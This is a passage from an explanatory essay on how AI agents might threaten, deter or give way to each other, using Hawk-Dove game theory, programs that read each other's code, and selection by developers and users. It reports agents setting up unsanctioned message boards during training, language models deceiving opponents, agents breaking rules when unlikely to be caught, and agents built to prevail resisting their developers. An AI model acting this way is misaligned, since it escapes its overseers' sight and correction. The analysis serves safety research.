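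There were warning signs before the July attack: OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, according to METR's account of a presentation OpenAI gave after the attack. OpenAI may have noticed the boards well before it disclosed them, but other agents were still able to set one up in July. Agents that keep learning before anyone responds may find that breaking the rules has no consequences.

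### Agents that can read each other's code

Once an attack has begun, a victim may do better to give way than to fight back, so its threat to retaliate is hard to believe. Software agents may be able to solve this problem in a way that animals cannot, because one program can show another exactly what it will do.

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz developed the idea of having each player submit a program instead of choosing a move. Each program can read the other player's program before it acts. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) defines a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither player can do better by submitting a different program.

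In the Hawk-Dove game, one such program would be "display if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise escalate". Two copies display and earn V/2 each. A player that submits any other program faces escalation, so it earns at most 0 if C exceeds V and (V − C)/2 if V exceeds C, both less than V/2. Restraint is therefore stable even if the players meet only once and the first blow would be decisive, because each program responds to what the other is about to do. Submitting the program also commits the player to escalating against a different program, even when backing down would earn more.

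But this program would attack a peaceful opponent whose code differed by a single space. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) calls the early methods brittle for this reason, and lists later ones in which programs prove facts about each other or simulate each other. In practice, however, analysing code was so unreliable in a 2013 tournament of programs that could read each other's code that the top finishers ignored it, according to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026). Language models are better at this, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found that they write programs that analyse an opponent's code and adapt to it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies* notes, though, that the models deceived as well as cooperated in these games.

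Aggressors can also commit themselves. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) explains that every equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium when players submit programs, because a program can ignore its input and always make the same move. When C exceeds V, the Hawk-Dove game has an equilibrium in which one player always attacks and the other always gives way. An agent whose published code always attacks can therefore make others retreat, much as a bull elephant in musth does.

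Hammond and colleagues warn that the ability to make credible commitments also enables extortion and could lead to a "commitment race", in which each side hurries to bind itself before the other does. If both commit to attacking, they fight, although each would have preferred to back down.

It is also unclear which code an agent should show. A language model's behaviour depends mostly on billions of numbers that nobody can read like a list of rules, so the ordinary program around it reveals little. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, players write their strategies in prose for a language model to interpret, which makes the strategies easier to read but more ambiguous. *Conditional Recall* points out that an agent's code may also change after others inspect it. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that this kind of mutual transparency had no practical uses yet. For now, code inspection is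 better evidence that agents could make credible threats than that they actually do.

### Which agents developers and users keep

Developers decide which AI models to train and release, and users decide which to keep using. Hammond and colleagues treat both kinds of decision as forms of selection and note that software can change much faster than a biological species.

These choices can favour aggression. Hendrycks expects competition to favour selfish agents, including agents that break rules when they are unlikely to get caught. Hammond and colleagues say that selecting agents by how well they do relative to others could encourage spite, because harming a rival then counts as a gain. The outcome may also depend on the model. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) in which successful strategies passed from one generation of agents to the next. Groups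 of Claude agents kept cooperating around 80% to 90% of the time, while cooperation among GPT-4 agents started at around 70% and declined.

Developers may instead produce agents that never fight back. If an agent mistakes a harmless request for an attack and locks another company out of its systems, its developer may face complaints or a lawsuit, whereas if it gives way too easily, its user may lose a little money and never notice. Hammond and colleagues suggest changing training data to make agents less vengeful. They recognise that a willingness to punish can be essential to cooperation, but think measured punishments would work better than vengefulness. Training that removed vengefulness could also remove measured retaliation, though this is conjecture.

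If most developers build agents that don't fight back, the result would resemble a population with many Doves. For example, if four developers each supply a quarter of all agents and only one builds agents that fight back, Retaliators make up a quarter of the population, which is less than the third needed to keep Hawks out when V = 2 and C = 4. Animal populations usually take many generations to lose their Retaliators by drift, but a developer can remove retaliation from its agents with one update to a popular model, and might not notice any difference until an attack.

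Users won't necessarily correct this. According to *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), an agent's worth to a buyer depends on which agents other buyers have. If most agents fight back, a buyer can save money or trouble by choosing one that doesn't and relying on the others to deter attackers. Even if attacks become common, a buyer does better with an agent that gives way when C exceeds V, although everyone would be safer if more agents resisted.

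Building more agents that retaliate has its own dangers. *Against racing to AGI* argues that AI systems built to prevail over a powerful adversary have particularly strong incentives to seek power, and that their designers have incentives to encourage this. An agent that is good at resisting other agents may also be good at resisting its developer. People could instead detect attacks and shut down the attackers, protecting agents that give way as police protect people who would lose a fight. The safety of those agents would then depend on how quickly and accurately people detected attacks.
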